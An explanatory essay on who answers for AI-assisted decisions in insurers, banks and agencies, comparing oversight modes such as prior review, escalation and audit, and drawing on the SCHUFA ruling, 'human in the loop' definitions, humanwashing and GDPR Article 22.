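# Who answers for AI decisions in organisations: four modes of human oversight

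## Accountability when an organisation decides with AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people check, stop or correct what an AI system does. Insurers, banks, employers and public agencies rely on such arrangements when they use AI to decide individual cases, such as whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, shortlist an applicant or release a payment. They usually assure people that there is a "human in the loop", a phrase that can describe several different ways of dividing the work between people and AI. How the work is divided affects both how well mistakes are caught and who has to answer for those that are missed.

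### What counts as an AI decision

An AI system might give a claim a score, such as an 82% probability of fraud. It might recommend an outcome, such as "deny". Or its output might trigger the outcome directly, so that a denial letter goes out without anyone opening the file.

An organisation's procedure determines whether an AI system's output is a recommendation or an automatic action. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not legally binding, give the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate to hire. The suggestion is a recommendation if people evaluate it, but a decision if the employer applies it automatically. A manager can therefore turn thousands of recommendations into decisions by removing the human evaluation step, without changing the software.

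Companies that sell scores tend to describe them as information for somebody else's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on that description in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

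According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The CJEU held that where a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision. It reasoned in part that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank could not supply one because banks generally do not know how the agency calculated the score.

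The Commission's guidelines reserve the word "decision" for fully automated processes, while the court applied it to a score that a bank still had to act on. They were interpreting different laws, so the two uses do not quite contradict each other. The court's approach is more useful for questions of accountability because it considers how much weight an output carries in practice. However, the court did not quantify "strongly", and a bank that departed from the score in a third of cases would be much harder to classify. In what follows, an AI decision is an outcome for a person in which an AI system's score, recommendation or action carried substantial weight, even if an employee took the final step. Until that outcome takes effect, the system's output is a proposal.

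### Who answers, and to whom

In everyday use, "accountable" is mostly a term of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained about this in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010). He cited a count showing that in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, but most hardly used the word again. Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue, which people define as they please, from accountability as a mechanism, which an observer can check for.

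An earlier article, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these parts is not accountability. An insurer that publishes its AI system's error rate is being transparent, but it is not yet accountable unless a specific body can question the figure and act on the answer. Accountability is also only one form of control, which includes giving staff orders in advance. It works by making people explain themselves afterwards.

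Scholars disagree about the last part of the definition, the possibility of consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes giving an account from merely volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they often get people redress.

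Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, but researchers have since extended the definition to algorithms. *Computer Says No* (2021) applies it to organisations that use algorithmic decision support. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that anyone harmed through blameworthy action almost always belongs to the forum and may demand an explanation. A wrongly refused claimant can ask for one, but she will usually need a court, an ombudsman or a regulator to get a judgement with consequences.

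Older confusions about accountability persist in research on large language models. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on these models and found that researchers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. Researchers also tend to invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

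Large organisations also create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can then hold to account the organisation itself, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the whole, or each individual for their own part. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the fairest for punishment. It also takes the most work, because someone has to reconstruct what each person did, which is unnecessary when the forum holds the organisation to account. AI adds more people to the decision, including those at the provider, the company that develops or supplies the system. The organisation that uses the system under its own authority is the deployer.

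Insurance supervisors have largely held the organisation accountable. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects the decisions insurers make with AI to comply with all applicable laws, according to its model bulletin (NAIC, 2023). The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, addressed its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) to national supervisors. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises the opinion as leaving insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, even when third parties developed them. Being responsible in this sense means at least that an insurer cannot simply refer questions about a decision to its supplier, though it does not imply that anyone at the insurer behaved badly.

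### One wrongly denied claim

Suppose a storm floods a policyholder's kitchen, and her policy covers flood damage. An analyst at the insurer has skipped a required check and loaded last year's list of exclusions into the AI system, and the system proposes to deny the claim. A reviewer, an employee who examines the system's proposals, compares this one with the same outdated list on the screen. The proposal looks right, so the insurer sends the denial.

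Almost anyone in this story might be called "responsible". The word covers five separate things, and in this case a different person or body holds each one.

| Term | Meaning | Holder in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a task | A duty, settled beforehand, to do something | The reviewer, whose job was to check the proposal |
| Responsibility for an outcome | Credit or blame afterwards | The analyst, who skipped the required check |
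| Authority | A recognised power to make, change or stop decisions | The head of claims, who can reopen issued denials and suspend the system |
| Accountability | An obligation to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences | The operations director, who must explain the error to the board |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay or be punished | The insurance company, which owes the policyholder her money |

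Small changes to the facts would change who is to blame in some of these cases. If the reviewer had been instructed to open the policy itself instead of relying on the list, much of the blame would shift from the analyst to the reviewer, though the harm would be the same. This fits a principle that Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, take from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff: what people are responsible for after the event depends on what their role obliged them to guard against before it.

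The director's position is the least intuitive, because the director has to answer for a claim they never saw. Baum and colleagues separate answering from being blamed. A person who answers may justify what happened by showing that there was no fault, or excuse it by admitting the fault and explaining why blame would be unfair. Blame is considered only if both fail. They call this kind of answerability "strict", borrowing the legal term for responsibility that does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. They want someone to owe an account even where there is a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

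The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can only answer for something if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity with a harm that nobody could foresee. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by Kiener, reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The director could not have spotted this particular claim, but could have required a second person to sign off every change to the exclusions list. The reply seems sound for the flooded kitchen, where the precaution is obvious. It is less convincing for harms so strange that no sensible precaution would have helped, where the duty to answer may amount to little more than a duty to turn up and explain. The argument also concerns one person supervising AI agents, and Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it covers institutions, so it supports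 the director's duty better than the company's.

Another of their points applies here. Making a second party answerable does not reduce the answerability of the first. If the supplier's software had also hidden the date of the exclusions list, the supplier would owe a full explanation of that, and the director's duty would be no smaller.

The company is liable for the policyholder's kitchen claim because the policy is a contract, and it would be liable even if its employees had made no mistakes. This liability is separate from the duty to explain to the board what went wrong, so meeting one does not meet the other.

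Trouble is most likely where an organisation gives someone a duty without the matching authority. A reviewer who must catch wrong denials but needs a manager's permission to reverse one cannot fully do her job. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that overseers need capacity, information and authority as well as a place in the process. In a two-person brokerage, the owner might hold four or five of the entries in the table at once, which is probably one reason people use the words interchangeably.

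### Four oversight modes and one fictional insurer

An oversight mode is a rule that fixes when a person acts on a machine's decision and what happens if the person does nothing. There are four to compare:

- In prior review, no decision takes effect until a person approves it.
- In exception-based escalation, the machine's decision takes effect unless a rule, a score or a monitoring person sends the case to human judgement.
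- In after-the-fact audit, decisions take effect first and people examine some or all of them later.
- In shared decision-making, a person and a machine both shape the judgement during the work, with no single point of handover.

Baum and Laux compare prior review to a gate and escalation to a switch. If a reviewer goes home early, the remaining claims wait under prior review, but under escalation the decisions that nobody stops go out anyway. A review counts as an audit only if the decision has already taken effect, regardless of how much time has passed. A weekly check of letters still sitting in the outbox is therefore not an audit, because the reviewer can still stop them.

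Shared decision-making is less clearly a separate mode of oversight than the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only three models, in which people approve each decision, intervene on exceptions or review aggregate performance. Baum and Laux distinguish the mixing of human and machine judgement from the person's place in the process. Their test is whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A reviewer who must approve every claim but sees only an AI-written summary of each might be doing prior review and shared decision-making at once.

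To compare the modes fairly, everything except the mode has to stay the same, so the comparison uses one fictional insurer with invented figures. It receives 10,000 claims a week, and an AI system proposes to pay or deny each one. The proposals are wrong for 500 claims, or 5%. Some of these errors would deny a valid claim, like the one for the flooded kitchen, and others would pay an invalid one. Nobody at the insurer knows beforehand which 500 proposals are wrong. Eight reviewers each work 35 hours a week, which gives a total of 280 hours, or 16,800 minutes, without deducting time for breaks, meetings or training.

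One simplifying assumption is that reviewers never overturn a correct proposal. Human review then can't do harm, and the number of wrong decisions left standing each week is 500 minus the number that reviewers correct. Real reviewers are less reliable. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which giving people algorithmic risk assessments sometimes made their decisions worse. At the fictional insurer, reviewers who looked at every claim and wrongly overturned just 1% of the correct proposals would add 95 errors a week. The assumption therefore overstates the benefit of human review, most of all in the modes where people handle the most claims.

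## What "human in the loop" leaves unspecified

An insurer could go from having staff sign off on every claim to having them audit a few, and still advertise a "human in the loop". The phrase covers both practices partly because businesses adopted it from several fields, each of which gave the human a different job.

### Three origins

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons to authorise serious actions, and in machine learning to give feedback that a system could learn from.

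In aviation, the loop was literal. An autopilot measures a plane's altitude, compares it with the altitude the pilot has chosen, adjusts the controls and measures again, with each adjustment affecting the next measurement. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), as early as 1965 a report for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The human did not have to make every adjustment. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of "supervisory control", in which a computer runs the control loop itself while a person occasionally reprograms it and continually receives information from it. A pilot in this position has to notice trouble and take over, which requires knowing what the plane is doing.

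Military writers were more interested in who gives the order to fire. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a human as in the loop if the weapon can use force only on a human command, and on the loop if the weapon selects targets and fires by itself but an operator can override it. A human in the loop may give the command some time before the weapon strikes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US Department of Defense's "human in the loop" category includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which use autonomous functions to hit a target that a person has identified.

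Specialists have interpreted US weapons policy differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the Defense Department's 2012 directive as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The Congressional Research Service reports that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that the required human judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The Department revised the directive in 2023, which may explain part of the difference.

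In machine learning, the person's work may have no effect on the case in front of them. Baum and Laux mention active learning, in which a system repeatedly picks the examples it is least certain about and a person labels them. *Society-in-the-Loop* gives the more familiar example of someone marking an email as spam. The email has already arrived, and the label helps the filter sort later ones.

Recent technical writing uses "human in the loop" in different senses. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the term for systems that take no action without a person's approval. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite, systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. It uses "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person keeps the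 final decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop from a system's first requirements to its governance, so the loop also includes interaction designers and model trainers.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose asking what would happen without the person, regardless of where that person stands. On their definition, a person is in the loop in the narrow sense (the gate in their comparison) if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop (the switch) if the process produces decisions by default, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

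A gate and a switch can look alike on a screen. Suppose a bank's analyst sees a payment with two buttons, "approve" and "block". If the payment waits until the analyst presses one of them, the analyst is a gate. If it goes out after ten minutes when the analyst presses neither, the analyst is a switch. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, whereas an influential scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts the two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if the time limit only added a little more automation.

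That seems right for accountability, if only because the arrangements leave different evidence. Every payment that passes a gate has a human act behind it, which an investigator can ask about. A payment that passes a switch may have no such act, and it would look the same whether the analyst studied it and found nothing wrong or never saw it.

The definitions concern only cause and effect. A reviewer who approves everything unread is still a human in the loop, because nothing goes out without their approval, but Baum and Laux do not count such a person as an overseer. For them, an overseer must be prepared for the work and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They treat overseeing as an on-the-loop role. A reviewer who has to approve each claim and also watch for patterns of error therefore has two roles, which can conflict because it is hard to keep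 a critical distance from a process one is running.

People on the loop can also act at different times:

- Synchronous involvement means monitoring decisions as they happen, with the power to step in before one takes effect. A weekly check of letters still in the outbox would count, as what Baum and Laux call "synchronous with latency".
- Asynchronous involvement means reviewing the system's work afterwards, for example in a weekly audit, and changing how it handles future cases.
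- Anticipatory involvement means setting limits beforehand, such as a rule that the system may never deny a flood claim, and revising them in the light of results. A limit that nobody can revisit while the system is in use is just part of its design.

Only synchronous involvement can change a decision in progress. When a system acts too fast for anyone to follow, anticipatory involvement may be the only option. The person then sets limits in advance and answers for those limits, not for each decision made within them.

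Baum and Laux define the asynchronous category by its effect on future decisions, so it has no obvious place for an auditor who reopens last month's denial and gets the claimant paid. The policyholder with the flooded kitchen would probably care more about being paid than about any improvement to the software.

### Where the process begins and ends

Whether someone is a gate or a switch depends on the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. In an emergency the car brakes too quickly for the driver to intervene, though a driver who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand has anticipatory involvement.

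*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses lifts to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If the task is only to carry people to the floor they request, lifts have had no human in the loop since lift operators left, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

An organisation can take advantage of this without saying anything false. Suppose an insurer's reviewers approve every denial, but its system also closes a file automatically if the claimant fails to send a document within 30 days. The insurer could truthfully say that a human approves every denial. Yet a claimant whose file the system closed is no better off than one whose claim was denied, and no person was involved in closing it.

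AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person specifying each one, make the boundaries even harder to draw. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", or procedures for AI agents that write software. It found that 36% of them included human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions, or for changes to live systems. An agent following such a procedure may have a human in the loop, in the narrow sense, when it deletes a database, but perhaps not during the hundred steps before that.

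Baum and Laux show that the boundary matters but give no rule for drawing it. For accountability, it makes sense to start from what happens to the affected person, such as not getting paid, and work backwards through everything that could have caused it. The CJEU did something similar in the SCHUFA case when it looked beyond the bank's refusal to the score that had almost entirely determined it.

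### Three ways of consulting a person

A person's approval may be necessary and still contribute very little. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify systems by how much the person can contribute. They use a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, which can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and carry on with the answer. Their oracle is a human, and they do not assume that the human is right or even consistent.

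A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch depending on the answer and the branches do not all have the same set of possible results. Suppose a machine is trying to guess the sum of two whole numbers, *m* and *k*, about which it knows nothing. Asking whether *m* is even does not narrow down the sum, because *k* could still be anything. If the machine then asks whether *k* is even, the two answers together determine whether the sum is even. Only the second question is a real query, but it would not be one without the first, so whether a question matters depends on the whole procedure.

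The number of real queries gives three set-ups, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner for drivers:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner presents one route, and the driver can take it or leave it. Stopping the process does not count as a result.
- In an endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer to it is the result. The planner might offer the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and one with regular fuel stations, and the driver picks.
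- In an involved interaction there is more than one real query, and there may be no limit on the number. The driver types in that they want to visit their sibling. The planner asks when, who else is going and what they need to bring, with later questions depending on earlier answers. It may end up proposing the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

Mathematically, the human can be treated as an oracle that the machine queries. In trivial monitoring, the machine's output does not depend on the human. An endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the machine queries the human once and outputs the reply. An involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the machine can query the human as often as it needs to.

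The formalism does not model human patience. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are almost mathematically equivalent to a single choice from a list of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) options. Most drivers could answer the questions, but nobody would read the list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people "do not operate like abstract oracles".

They favour involved interaction because it gives the human the most influence, though they accept that it makes responsibility harder to trace. They also warn that a set-up's true type is difficult to verify, because it is much harder to show that a human's answers matter than that a human is present. The operator might only have to say what one plus one is, or might give a serious judgement that has no effect on the result. Human input can also stop mattering through habit. They describe SCHUFA's scoring as an endpoint action that slipped back into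 trivial monitoring, and blame automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

### A person who can only accept or stop

The two schemes differ on one of the most common arrangements in business, in which a reviewer must approve each denial before it goes out and whose only alternative is to stop it. Baum and Laux would put this reviewer in the loop, since no denial goes out without approval. Chiodo and colleagues would call the arrangement trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop with no power except to stop the process.

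The two accounts also disagree about a supervisor who need not act but may rewrite any decision. Baum and Laux place this supervisor on the loop because their test is whether the process needs the person. Chiodo and colleagues test whether the person can affect the outcome, and they count uninvited interventions as human input too. For them, the same supervisor could be performing an endpoint action or even taking part in an involved interaction.

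For yes-or-no decisions, the category can depend on what happens after a rejection, which the reviewer may never see. If rejecting a proposed denial leaves the claim undecided until someone else picks it up, the reviewer can only accept the denial or stop it. If rejecting it causes the insurer to pay, the reviewer is choosing between two outcomes, which is an endpoint action. Two insurers could therefore fall into different categories even if their reviewers use identical screens.

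The two schemes can be used together. We can use Baum and Laux's question to establish whether a bad decision could have gone out without the reviewer, and the question from Chiodo and colleagues to establish whether the reviewer could have produced a better one. It would be unfair to ask a reviewer why she did not offer the policyholder part of the money if the software gave her no way to do so.

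### Eight omissions

Both schemes describe how a process works, and neither is meant to settle who must explain it afterwards. A claimant, a court or a regulator would need to know eight things that "human in the loop" leaves out. The table applies them to four invented systems, any of which a supplier could sell under that description:

- A claims system proposes denials, and a reviewer approves each one.
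- A payments system releases transfers after two hours unless an analyst blocks them.
- A hiring system ranks 400 applicants, sends the top 20 to a recruiter and rejects the other 380.
- A lending system decides every application, and staff label a sample of its past decisions so that it can learn from them.

| What the phrase omits | Claims | Payments | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A claims reviewer | A fraud analyst | A recruiter | Two credit officers |
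| When | Before each denial | During the two-hour delay | After the ranking | A month after the decisions |
| What silence means | The claim waits | The payment goes out | The top 20 wait, and the rejections stand | Every decision stands |
| What the person may change | Nothing, except by stopping a denial | Nothing, except by blocking a payment | Who gets an interview, from the top 20 | Future decisions only |
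| With what information and time | An AI-written summary, for two minutes | A risk score, with hundreds of payments in the queue | Twenty full applications, for an afternoon | Complete files, for one day a month |
| For what the person answers | Whether the denial fits the policy | The payments they opened | The choice among the 20 | The accuracy of the labels |
| To whom | A team leader | The head of fraud | The hiring manager | The data team |
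| With what consequences | Retraining or a warning | A poor appraisal | None | None |

Only the claims system has a human in the loop, in the narrow sense, for every denial. The hiring system has one for the 20 applicants the recruiter sees but not for the other 380 (95%). The credit officers have the best information of anyone in the table, but they cannot help the borrowers whose files they read.

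The lower rows contain problems that technical documentation would not reveal. The fraud analyst answers only for the payments she opened, so nobody at her level answers for the ones she had no time to open. The recruiter and the credit officers are not accountable by Bovens's definition, because they face no consequences. A supplier could not fill in these rows, because only the deployer can decide what its staff answer for and to whom.

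The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to classify people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, so their authority to change the outcome did little to make their judgement independent. The Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, recommends presuming that decisions are automated when staff rely this heavily on a system.

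In the other case, the outside advisers had no authority at all. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that this vagueness benefits the people selling AI. Their term, modelled on "greenwashing", describes language that presents a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. Some legal protections cover only decisions made without human involvement, so a company may also have a legal reason to mention a human without giving details.

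Part of their case is about the metaphor. In a control loop like the autopilot's, instructions go out and their effects come back. In a system that decides on loans, information arrives from many places and the decision does not routinely return to them, so there isn't really a loop to be in. The everyday expression adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means sending them information without expecting them to act on it. A bank's customers may take the phrase to mean that someone is controlling the system as a pilot would, when that person's role is closer to being kept informed.

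Critics of autonomous weapons had already made a related complaint. A Human Rights Watch (2013) briefing paper classified some weapons as fully autonomous even though a person was technically on the loop, because supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

The charge is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common the practice is. They propose surveys and fieldwork among human overseers, which would help. They suspect humanwashing wherever a human in a decision process has no evident effect, but this rule of thumb needs some care. A reviewer who rejects nothing for a week may be approving denials unread, or the proposals may all have been sound, and nobody could tell which from the approvals alone.

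### What the human is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price start from the purpose of having a human involved. For their analysis of existing law, they define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes many people whom other writers describe as "on the loop", as well as people who are useless at the job. They chose the definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they also call it misleading because it draws attention away from the people who designed the system, selected its data or decided to use it.

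They list nine roles that a human in the loop might have, and one person can have several at once. Someone in a corrective role fixes the system's errors, adapts its general recommendations to unusual cases or counteracts its biases. Someone in a resilience role takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. Other roles benefit the people affected by the decision. A person in a justificatory role gives them reasons for it, and one in a dignitary role makes sure that they are not treated as mere objects.

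The remaining roles have less to do with the quality of the decision. A human in an accountability role is there to be held liable or censured. A friction role is meant to slow the process down, an interface role to help people use the system, and a "warm body" role to preserve a human job. A stand-in role is meant to show that somebody has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not the action works. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

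The roles require different powers. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone meant to justify decisions must understand how the system reached them, but does not have to be able to change them. Someone kept only to absorb blame needs no powers. The claims reviewer in the table, who has two minutes and an AI-written summary, is poorly equipped to correct errors but well suited to slowing the process down.

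Even a person whose role is to correct errors may leave many uncorrected. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, which accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Of the accusations that a human had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between the two figures does not reliably measure the effect of human review.

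Stated purposes can also be misleading. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may argue that they are needed to catch mistakes, and sometimes they are. But if the aim is fewer mistakes, better software might achieve it more cheaply, though it would not protect the jobs. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role they intend the human to play, or at least to make designers say so. They suggest lighter scrutiny for designers who can defend their answer, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those who refuse to give one.

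### The case for a loose term

A loose term like "human in the loop" is useful while a design is unsettled. A team building a claims system may know it wants people involved before it knows which claims will need them, and a strict definition could commit it too early. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to stop using the loop as its framework, concedes that the phrase is a simple way to express how people relate to automated processes and was helpful for simpler systems.

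The US government has defended another loose term on similar grounds. Its weapons policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

This is a good argument against imposing one answer on every system, but a weaker one for leaving the answers unspecified in any particular case. The weapons policy itself supplements the word "appropriate" with requirements for training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. An insurer could likewise use "human in the loop" as a heading with specific commitments underneath.

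Once a system is in use, several of the eight questions have answers even if nobody has written them down. If the fraud analyst does nothing, for example, the payment either goes out or it doesn't. But the organisation can still leave open what she answers for, to whom and with what consequences. If it leaves those questions until something goes wrong, it will have to settle them when everyone involved has a reason to prefer a particular answer.

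## Prior review of every decision

Under prior review, an AI system can only propose decisions, and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. This seems to establish in advance that the approver answers for a wrong decision. But European courts and regulators have not been satisfied with a signature alone, because it shows that someone approved the decision but not what they did before approving it.

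### From proposal to signature

At the fictional insurer, each claim goes through six steps:

1. The insurer's software gathers the claim form, the policy, any photographs and the policyholder's earlier claims.
2. The AI system compares these with the policy terms and proposes to pay or deny.
3. The proposal joins a queue. The policyholder hears nothing yet.
4. A reviewer opens the proposal and sees a short reason for it, along with whatever parts of the file the screen displays.
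5. The reviewer approves the proposal or overturns it.
6. The software records the reviewer's name and the time, then sends the money or the denial letter.

The reviewer fully controls only the fifth step. Other people chose what the screen displays and how many proposals she has to get through in a day. She is also under constant pressure to go faster, because nothing leaves the queue without a reviewer. If all eight reviewers stopped work for a week, 10,000 policyholders would wait, including the 9,500 whose proposals were correct.

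### Why the approver seems to answer

The argument for holding the reviewer answerable has three premises. The decision could not have gone out without her, she could have known it was wrong, and she was free to refuse. If all three are true, it would be odd to let her blame the software. We expect an engineer who certifies a bridge to have checked the calculations, whoever or whatever produced them.

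Prior review makes the first premise true by definition, but the premise is also true of other people. The insurer would not have denied the claim for the flooded kitchen if the analyst had loaded the right list of exclusions. The denial also needed a reviewer's approval, but not necessarily hers. A colleague who opened the file instead would probably have seen the same screen and approved the same denial. This doesn't excuse a careless reviewer, since two people can make the same careless mistake. But if every reviewer would have approved the denial, the cause is probably something they share, such as the screen or the workload.

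### What a reviewer can learn in 101 seconds

Whether the reviewer could have known about an error depends largely on how much time she had. The insurer's eight reviewers have 16,800 minutes a week for 10,000 claims, or about 101 seconds per claim. That is enough time to read a summary and check that an invoice matches the amount claimed, but not to read a whole policy.

Suppose the reviewers catch 40% of the errors. They correct 200 of the 500 wrong proposals each week, and the other 300 go out with a human signature. The share of wrong decisions falls from 5% to 3%, and the reviewers spend an average of 84 minutes reviewing for each error they correct.

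Some of the 300 errors, such as an invoice that didn't match, were visible on the screen, and the reviewer could have caught them by paying attention. But in the case of the flooded kitchen, the screen showed the same outdated list that the AI system had used, so looking harder at it would not have helped.

The difficult cases are errors that a reviewer could find only by reading the whole file. If that takes ten minutes, she could do it for any one claim by using the time for five others, but she could not do it for all 1,250 claims in her week. An investigator who looks at a single wrong denial and asks why she never opened the file will be misled, because the reason is that she had 1,249 other claims to review.

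Giving every claim ten minutes would take 48 reviewers. With eight, the insurer would finish 1,680 claims a week and add 8,320 to the queue. An insurer that can't afford the staff or accept the delay has in effect decided to let its reviewers sign off on claims without noticing many of the errors in them.

An outsider would struggle to tell good reviewing from bad by counting approvals. A reviewer who never reads the proposals approves 100% of them, a perfect reviewer approves 95%, and the insurer's actual reviewers approve 98%. This range narrows as the AI system improves.

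Some real reviewers appear to have had much less time. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the US news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A computer system had already flagged treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Their signatures mattered legally because many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

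Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system matches codes to speed up payment for routine procedures and does not use AI. It also said that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. That last point is fair, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

ProPublica's average does not measure how many of the denials were wrong, and a simple comparison of codes could be right nearly every time. But the average makes the second premise very hard to defend for any individual denial, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The fictional insurer's reviewers have about 100 seconds, which is 84 times as long.

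### Freedom to refuse

A reviewer may notice an error and still approve the decision. Chiodo and colleagues cite work by Sterz and others, which says an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The second premise mostly concerns understanding, while the third depends on power and self-control.

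Even when a reviewer has the formal power to overturn a proposal, the time it takes can discourage her from using it. The figure of 1.68 minutes holds only if overturning a proposal takes no longer than approving it. If the insurer requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, the 200 corrections use up 2,000 minutes a week, and the average time left for examining a claim falls to 1.48 minutes. A reviewer with a daily target would notice that approving is the quickest way to meet it, since each refusal takes time she needs for other claims.

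Chiodo and colleagues think that people who can only accept or halt a process may be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and lacking the courage to stop it. They also see an advantage in letting people halt a process without correcting it, because reviewers then only have to recognise that something is wrong. If they had to supply the right answer, they would need to be as capable as the machine at the original task. For example, a reviewer who suspects that a repair estimate is too low, but doesn't know what the repair should cost, can more easily refuse it if the software has a button for "look at this again".

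The argument works well for errors that the reviewer had time to see and was free in practice to reverse. For other errors, she can still explain what she checked and what she could not, which is a form of answering. Blaming her for the result would be unfair, and whoever allotted 101 seconds to each claim has more to explain than she does.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The limits in Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to a significant decision only if it is solely automated, so a company has a reason to show that a person took part.

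The idea is older than the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision that gets only a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

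Article 22 allows a company to automate a significant decision completely, without prior human review, if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. An insurer in the EU could therefore try to justify automatic denials as necessary for its contracts and offer these safeguards, or it could stay outside Article 22 by having people review the claims, provided the review is more than a formality.

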